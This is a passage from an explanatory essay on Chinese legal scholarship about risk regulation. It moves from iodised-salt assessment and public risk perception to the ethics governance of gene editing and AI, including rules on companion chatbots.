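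However, officials shape the assessment before it begins. Under the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's guide to food risk analysis, managers write the questions, set the policy that assessors follow, provide the money and decide whether to commission an assessment at all. In China, the National Health Commission also sets up and manages the expert committee and approves its work plan. The committee has some independence because it must endorse the results before they go to the Commission. But health officials are also responsible for food safety standards, so they commission the evidence for their own rules. The ministry's questions about salt concerned a programme that the government had promoted for fifteen years.

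Wang Guisong (2026), a law professor at Renmin University, argues in *作为治理工具的风险评估* ("Risk Assessment as a Tool of Governance") that a risk assessment the state carries out or approves is an act of government, and that the general requirements of administrative law apply to it. Assessors have discretion over scope and method, and they often disagree because the science is uncertain. China's national standard on risk terminology even makes judging whether a risk is tolerable part of the assessment, which removes the boundary between assessing a risk and deciding whether to accept it.

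Wang distinguishes between two kinds of assessment. For a proposed factory or railway, the developer prepares a report on its environmental effects, and construction can't start until the environmental authority approves it. Wang wants the authority to have other experts test this report. When an agency organises the assessment itself, as with food, Wang wants it to defer strongly to its experts' results and check only how they reached them. Wang also sees less need for public participation in food assessments, because they concern general hazards and are more technical.

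The salt calculation is a reason to doubt that last step. A missing limit for small children affects millions of families, and an official who checked only the procedure could easily overlook it. Wang does accept that even food assessments rest on standards that are partly social, and would let outsiders scrutinise their premises. That scrutiny would need to happen before the committee finishes its work, but the 2021 rules provide for explaining the results to the public only after they are published.

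Cheng proposes peer review, in which independent specialists check whether the evidence supports what an agency says about it. In 2005 the White House Office of Management and Budget required American federal agencies to obtain such a review before publishing important scientific information. The reviewers are supposed to examine the data and reasoning, not the policy. Their advice usually doesn't bind the agency, which can still consider cost and public acceptance. Reviewers make it harder for officials to present a policy choice as a scientific finding, because they identify what the evidence doesn't show.

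Cheng also sets out the drawbacks of review. It costs money and delays rules, and the campaign group Public Citizen complained that this would benefit the industries that agencies regulate. Reviewers who come in late tend to start making policy judgments, which leaves the decision to people who aren't accountable for it. The losing side can use every flaw they find to attack the decision. Critics called the Environmental Protection Agency's scientific advisers something close to a rubber stamp. An independent review of the salt assessment would still have been worth the delay, given how many people it affected. But reviewers have no special authority to say how many cases of thyroid disease are worth accepting to prevent one case of brain damage.

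### Do ordinary people fear the wrong things?

One objection to giving the public a say on such questions is that people are bad judges of risk. *风险认知模式及其行政法制之意蕴* (Qi Jiangang, 2009), a study of how experts and the public perceive risk, opens with a survey in which the American psychologist Paul Slovic asked both groups about 30 activities and technologies. The public ranked nuclear power the most dangerous, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the public ranked them 24th.

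Qi traces the gap to two causes. The first is that people misjudge how common a danger is because they go by how easily they can remember an example, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from asthma. The second is a difference in values. Experts typically go by the expected loss, while ordinary people also care whether those at risk chose the danger, whether they can control it, whether it falls on the weak and whether it threatens the next generation. A survey that only ranks dangers can't separate the two causes, so the experts' low ranking of nuclear power's danger doesn't prove that the public was mistaken.

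Public fear can misdirect an agency. After a series of scandals over food additives, nine Chinese ministries launched a campaign in December 2008 and inspected more than 1.36 million businesses in its first phase. Food safety specialists considered contamination by microbes the bigger danger, but Qi found no comparable campaign against it. Still, the public had reason to be alarmed, because the scandals included melamine in baby milk, which had made more than 290,000 infants ill.

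Another of Qi's examples weakens the objection. In a survey during the SARS epidemic of 2003, 78.7% of respondents said hospitals were the easiest place to catch the disease. Qi contrasts this with expert assurances that infection in hospital was unlikely and that SARS was much less deadly than flu, citing a newspaper interview with a psychologist. In fact, the public was right about hospitals, which were among the main places where SARS spread, and the disease killed roughly one in ten of the people known to have caught it worldwide.

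The American judge Stephen Breyer proposed that a small, elite group of experienced officials rank risks across government. Qi values the technical side of this plan but thinks it isn't democratic enough, since people won't cooperate with a policy that ignores what they care about. Qi would start from the experts' numbers and adjust them for the qualities that concern the public. Qi's model is China's ban on adding any melamine to food. American regulators had judged intake below 2.5 parts per million harmless, but the Chinese government took account of the special position of infants. By 2011, in *我国食品安全风险规制模式之转型*, Qi was arguing for a cooperative system in which agencies, affected parties, experts and the public all help to set the agenda and the standards.

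The adjustment needs a limit, because otherwise officials could treat any panic as an expression of public values. A workable test is whether people would still object if they were better informed. If a coastal family avoids iodised salt because it thinks seafood provides enough iodine, officials can check that belief against intake figures. A family that objects to having no choice of salt may accept those figures and still object. Officials should correct the mistake about iodine and weigh the objection about choice.

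### Consultation without power

Agencies can also consult people and then do as they planned. Wang's account of Chinese court cases on environmental approvals gives this objection a good deal of support. In Hangzhou, 204 residents challenged the approval of a road project. The environmental bureau had approved the final report the day it received it, leaving no time for the public notice and survey that provincial rules required, so the court cancelled the approval. In Dongtai, four households won because officials had approved a bathhouse next to their homes without telling them they could ask for a hearing.

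These residents won on procedure, so the bureau could hold the missing consultation and approve the same project again. When residents in Shanghai challenged a high-voltage substation, the court accepted a meeting of experts as a form of public participation at the approval stage. It also noted that the developer's report documented 180 questionnaires and gave reasons for accepting or rejecting the public's comments. Wang regards this review as somewhat stricter than usual, but the court didn't ask whether the comments had received proper weight. Courts defer more on technical matters. In a case about noise and vibration from the Beijing–Shenyang railway, the judges checked whether the assessment used the right standards and whether it was clearly unreasonable, and left the rest to the ministry.

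Giving residents a veto would go too far the other way, because almost every substation has neighbours who would prefer it elsewhere. Chen's work on siting hazardous plants treats perception as part of what an assessment must examine. Chen bases participation on people's interests, their knowledge and the risk they bear. These grounds support different claims. Neighbours who will live with the noise have a right to defend themselves, whereas the general public mainly contributes information or criticism. Wang makes a similar distinction and complains that the environmental rules overlook the neighbours.

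Zhang Chujia (2021), in *环境风险规制中的民意困局及其破解*, expects fair procedure to bridge disagreements about environmental risk that expertise can't resolve, but that is too hopeful if the procedure starts after officials have settled the plan. American energy officials spent years trying to establish a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada while treating local opposition as ignorance. As Qi recounts, they later reorganised and promised better risk management, but found it very hard to win back trust.

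Wang's most useful proposal is to require reports to compare alternatives, which in other countries often include not building. Residents can then argue for a particular option, and a court can check whether the agency considered it. This requirement, combined with early consultation and a duty to answer objections, gives people a real chance to change the result without letting them make the decision.

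For salt, the alternatives would include different iodine levels and selling plain salt alongside iodised. Selling both would meet the complaint about choice, though no arrangement can give the neighbours of a substation a similar choice. But a pregnant woman in a low-iodine area who buys plain salt also chooses for her child, so the government would still have to decide how strongly to steer her towards iodised salt.

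## How did Zhao extend the theory to the ethics of technology and to AI?

A family can accept the iodine figures and still want a choice of salt for reasons other than health. In 2022 Zhao published two articles on effects of technology that trouble people even though they may cause no physical injury. He wrote *科技治理的伦理之维及其法治化路径* ("The Ethical Dimension of Science-Technology Governance and Its Legalization") with Xie Yaowen of CUPL's Institute of Law and Economics. In *科技治理“伦理化”的法律意涵*, which he wrote alone, he asks what the "ethicalisation" (伦理化) of technology governance means for law.

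### Harm that nobody can measure

According to the abstract of Zhao's article, governments used to regulate technology mainly for physical risks to health and the environment. They now also respond to its effects on human agency, the rules of social life and values. Zhao calls this widening ethicalisation.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, and a survey finds that 30,000 of its million users talk to it more than to any person. Some people will think these users are losing the habit of human company, and others will think they are lonely people who finally have something to talk to.

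Everyone agrees that an illness caused by a food additive would be bad, and they dispute how likely it is, so more research can narrow the disagreement. Even if the survey of chatbot users were perfectly accurate, people would still disagree about whether it had found a harm.

Several of the tools for acting under uncertainty then stop working. Nobody can calculate the totals that the minimax rule compares, and no trial can set an upper limit on damage to friendship as it can on the risk from an additive. Proportionality still applies in part, because an agency can ask whether a notice reminding users that they are talking to a machine would achieve its stated aim as well as a ban would. But the agency has no common unit for weighing the burden against the benefit.

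Zhao names three difficulties of his own: the relationship between technology and society is uncertain, it is hard to open decisions to a wider range of considerations, and ethical positions differ and change. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is an example of such a change. Ulrich Beck feared that the genetic techniques it made possible would leave the meaning of life and death uncertain, but IVF itself is now routine treatment in much of the world.

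Zhao also warns lawmakers against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adjust. He wants law to protect people's capacity to adapt. This is attractive but hard to apply, because adaptation can look much like resignation. If users have stopped objecting to AI companions in ten years, they may have found a good use for them or forgotten what they lost. A regulator who takes their silence as approval has accepted the determinism Zhao warns against.

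### Is technology neutral?

Zhao thinks lawyers must reconsider their habit of separating a technology from its use because of technology's ethical effects. Food regulators, for example, can usually set a limit for a substance without asking why anyone eats it. Zhao and Xie similarly argue that law shouldn't treat technology simply as a neutral tool, because technology carries values.

The modest version of that claim is that design makes some uses more likely than others. For example, a chatbot that messages users who have been away will probably keep more of them talking than one that doesn't. A much stronger version is that a technology is good or bad whatever anyone does with it. Zhao's proposals need only the modest version. The strong one would undermine them, because there would be little point in regulating use if use made no difference.

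Gene editing shows why both design and use matter. CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, can repair a blood cell in a sick adult, and the change ends with that patient. If a doctor makes the same cut in an embryo and implants the embryo, the child's descendants may inherit the change.

### Biomedical research and the edited babies

Biomedical research connects Zhao's work on food and drugs with his work on ethics. He turned to it at Harvard, and appears to have written an article on bringing the ethical regulation of such research under law, *生物医学研究伦理规制的法治化*. Besides the familiar risk of injuring participants, researchers can wrong people without injuring them, for instance by enrolling them without their consent.

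Zheng Ge (2019), a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examines China's best-known case in *迈向生命宪制* ("Towards a Constitution of Life"). On 26 November 2018, the People's Daily website reported that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had produced the first babies whose genes had been edited to resist HIV. The virus uses a protein called CCR5 to enter immune cells. Nearly 1% of white people are naturally immune because the gene for that protein has mutated, and He Jiankui tried to create similar protection in embryos. On the afternoon of the report, 122 biologists and doctors condemned the experiment.

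Provincial investigators found that He had deliberately evaded supervision and used a technique whose safety and effectiveness were uncertain. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. That offence missed the main issue because it depended on He's lack of a medical licence. Implanting edited embryos became a separate crime only in March 2021.

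Zheng shows how little the specific rules could have done. The hospital had an ethics committee but hadn't registered it with the authorities, and registration wouldn't necessarily have stopped the experiment. National guidelines on embryonic stem cells forbade implanting research embryos but set no penalty. Individual rights didn't make up for the weak rules. The parents signed the consent forms, but the people whose genes He changed couldn't object. Any side effects may appear many years later, which makes a lawsuit even less useful here than for a pesticide residue.

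Chinese law has since widened its protection. The 2023 measures on ethics review of life science and medical research are meant to protect human dignity as well as life and health. They cover studies that use only samples or information, including records of behaviour, so they can apply to researchers who have no physical contact with participants. In September 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on clinical research and the clinical use of new biomedical technologies, effective 1 May 2026. It ranks above ministries' rules, whose low rank was one of Zheng's complaints. But Zheng wanted a basic law on human genes, debated in the legislature, and this regulation comes from the executive.

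### Upstream duties and downstream rules

Zhao divides the law's task between "upstream" research and design and "downstream" use. He argues that the law should set principles and procedures that build ethical reflection into the upstream stage, so that researchers consider more than whether the product works. Once the product is in use, he thinks the law should respond to what people do with it.

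For the invented companion chatbot, an upstream rule could require the company to record why the chatbot messages absent users, what objections staff or outsiders raised, and what the company changed as a result. A downstream rule could stop a care home from using the chatbot in place of staff, a use its designers can't foresee. But if the law waits until every use is visible, many people may already rely on the product, and changing it will be harder.

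Much of this comes from the law on physical risk, which requires officials to follow procedures when nobody knows the right limit. In Zhao's articles on ethics, researchers and companies have to follow such procedures too. Unlike an agency, a company has no public mandate and earns money from the product it is judging.

Zhao and Xie propose three kinds of institution to deal with this:

- a standing system for ethical deliberation;
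- rules of conduct at several levels;
- self-regulation by society, which the state in turn regulates.

In Zhao's scheme, deliberation produces guidance, the guidance then acquires some binding force, and the state supervises the organisations that apply it. The scheme needs this supervision to be consistent with Zhao's earlier work, where he distrusted professional food claimants because they answered to nobody. A company's ethics committee that answers only to the company would have the same defect.

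But supervising a committee is harder than testing milk. In *论数据平台组织结构作为个人信息保护合规的工具*, Zhang Dongyang (2024) considers a comparable method, in which law uses the internal structure of data platforms to protect personal information. Zhang warns that regulating how a company is organised is more demanding for legislators than regulating its outward behaviour. An inspector can confirm that a committee met and kept minutes, but can't easily tell whether it would ever stop a profitable product.

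Guidance with "some" binding force also makes punishment difficult. Zhao argues in work on penalties that they must be foreseeable, but nobody can reliably foresee a fine for breaching an ethical standard that is still changing. The state could mostly avoid this problem by punishing only procedural failures, such as skipping a review or hiding a known objection. A company that reviewed its product honestly and reached an unpopular conclusion might have to change the product, but it wouldn't be fined for being wrong.

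### Should experts and legislators divide the work?

Zheng thinks the usual approach to risk regulation mixes up questions of fact with disputes about what is right, and prefers to separate them more cleanly. In Zheng's view, specialist regulators should control technical risks, such as the risk that CRISPR cuts the wrong piece of DNA, while public debate and legislation should decide whether a purpose is legitimate.

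Zheng would allow supervised editing to treat or prevent disease if its risks are controllable and its effects can be verified. Editing to enhance people would stay in the laboratory, because nobody can control its risks and its effects may take generations to appear.

Some history supports Zheng's distrust of experts on the ethical questions. At Asilomar in California in 1975, more than 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, concluded that most work on recombinant DNA should continue with safeguards. Forty years later, two of the main organisers helped convene a similar meeting on gene editing, which reached much the same conclusion but called for a halt to attempts to edit embryos for birth. Researchers also have money at stake. He Jiankui was the legal representative of six companies, one of which raised 218 million yuan in 2018.

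Zheng doesn't find ethics committees reassuring, because they are based in hospitals and bioethicists who work with doctors for years become part of the medical profession. Zheng prefers the French national committee, which President François Mitterrand set up in 1983 and which is outside the ministries. Of its 40 members, the president appoints five, 19 are chosen for their knowledge of ethics, and 16 come from research institutions, so scientists have a strong voice but not a majority.

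Zheng's evidence of self-interest is weaker for Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics. In 2018 the Council found heritable editing ethically acceptable if it served the welfare of the future person and didn't deepen social division. Someone with nothing to gain could reach the same conclusion. British law also allows clinics to implant only embryos with unaltered DNA, with a narrow exception for preventing mitochondrial disease, which contradicts Zheng's claim that Britain has no general ban and decides case by case.

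He Jiankui's experiment exposes a bigger problem with the division. Its stated purpose was to prevent disease, which supports leaving the decision to experts, but it was heritable and its effects were uncertain, which supports a ban. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, which Zheng presents as a model of democratic lawmaking, avoids this problem by making it a crime to alter human reproductive genes for use in reproduction, whatever the purpose. It exempts laboratory work that doesn't lead to reproduction.

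Facts and values are also hard to separate in smaller decisions. Under a Chinese draft regulation of February 2019, ethics reviewers were to judge whether the risk to participants was reasonable given the expected benefit. Zheng would leave this judgement to specialists in the field. A geneticist can estimate the chance that gene editing will cut DNA in the wrong place, but expertise in genetics doesn't settle how large a chance parents may accept on a child's behalf. The iodised salt committee faced the same difficulty when it compared the risks of too much iodine with those of too little.

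Zhao's combined inquiry into technology and ethics handles such decisions better, because the people who estimate a risk also have to discuss whether it is worth taking. He is much vaguer about who has the final say. In his abstract he calls for "moderate" democratisation, which could mean anything from a questionnaire to a vote. Zheng's approach suits a few major questions, such as whether anyone may edit embryos intended for birth, because a legislature can debate such a question for a year and then settle it, but no legislature could do that for each design choice in a chatbot.

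### When ethics review becomes a formality

Upstream regulation depends on reviewers doing their job properly. Zhao Jingwu (2025), a legal scholar at Beihang University, finds in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that Chinese ethics review is often an empty formality. Zhao Jingwu attributes this failure in AI to confusion about the purpose of review, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure unclear. If reviewers don't know whether they are certifying safety, checking legality or giving moral advice, it is easiest for them to approve the file.

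Zhao Jingwu proposes treating ethics review as a judgment of whether an innovation is reasonable. Its standards come from social ethics, which aren't legally compulsory, so the result shouldn't work like a legal verdict. The authorities would consider it alongside a security risk assessment when deciding what measures to take. Only organisations working in sensitive fields would have to set up a review committee.

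Limiting compulsory committees makes sense if the alternative is thousands of committees that approve everything. But someone has to know in advance which fields are sensitive, and a companion chatbot might have passed for harmless entertainment. Zhao Jingwu partly addresses this problem by applying review to new ways of using AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and technology companies that act as gatekeepers. The first category would include the chatbot, at least when it was new.

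Copying the hospital model would probably not be enough. Li Xueyao (2024), in *人工智能伦理的法律性质* ("The Legal Nature of AI Ethics"), compares AI ethics with biomedical ethics and finds three features that should shape the law. Engineers can build some moral rules into the technology itself, the right rule depends more on the setting, and the procedure has to follow the technical process.

A hospital committee typically approves a written plan for a defined group of patients, whereas an AI developer may put one model into a toy, a bank and a clinic, then change it the following month. A single approval before launch would provide little information about any of these uses. Li's comparison therefore supports Zhao's pairing of upstream and downstream rules, but it also implies more work for reviewers, who, according to Zhao Jingwu's evidence, already do a smaller job badly.

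### Personal data and generative AI

Both of Zhao's articles on ethics came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He appears to have moved on to data the next year with the article "'基于风险'的个人信息保护？" ("'Risk-Based' Protection of Personal Information?"). The title doesn't indicate how he answers the question.

A risk-based approach makes an organisation's duties depend on how much harm its use of data might do. Liu Shaoyu (2023) defends this approach for government databases in *数字政府建设中个人信息保护的风险规制路径*. Liu combines precaution with risk management and risk communication, and interprets people's rights over their data in light of risk. The approach lets an agency concentrate on a leak of medical records and worry less about a leak of office telephone numbers. It is less helpful to people who object to being watched even if nothing leaks, because a low risk score doesn't address their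 objection.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Any comment Zhao has made on the measures is hard to find, and his general theory doesn't show whether he would approve of the exemption.

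China still has no comprehensive AI statute. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Scholars have written their own drafts. One, by a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated regulator and license high-risk activities. Another, by a group at Zhao's university, would also base regulation on risk.

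The government has begun to regulate products much like the invented companion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 and the final rules in April 2026. The rules treat emotional dependence as a risk, which clearly extends regulation beyond physical harm. Zhao isn't known to have discussed them.

The draft covers services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to interact emotionally with users. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei, lawyers at Han Kun, note in a 2026 commentary that "emotional interaction" may need further definition. It is unclear, for example, whether a customer service chatbot that apologises warmly would count.

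Dependence is just as hard to define. A regulator that counted hours of use could misjudge it, because a widower who chats for three hours every evening may be coping well, while a student who talks for one hour may be avoiding everyone else. A company required to reduce hours could do so without making either of them less dependent.
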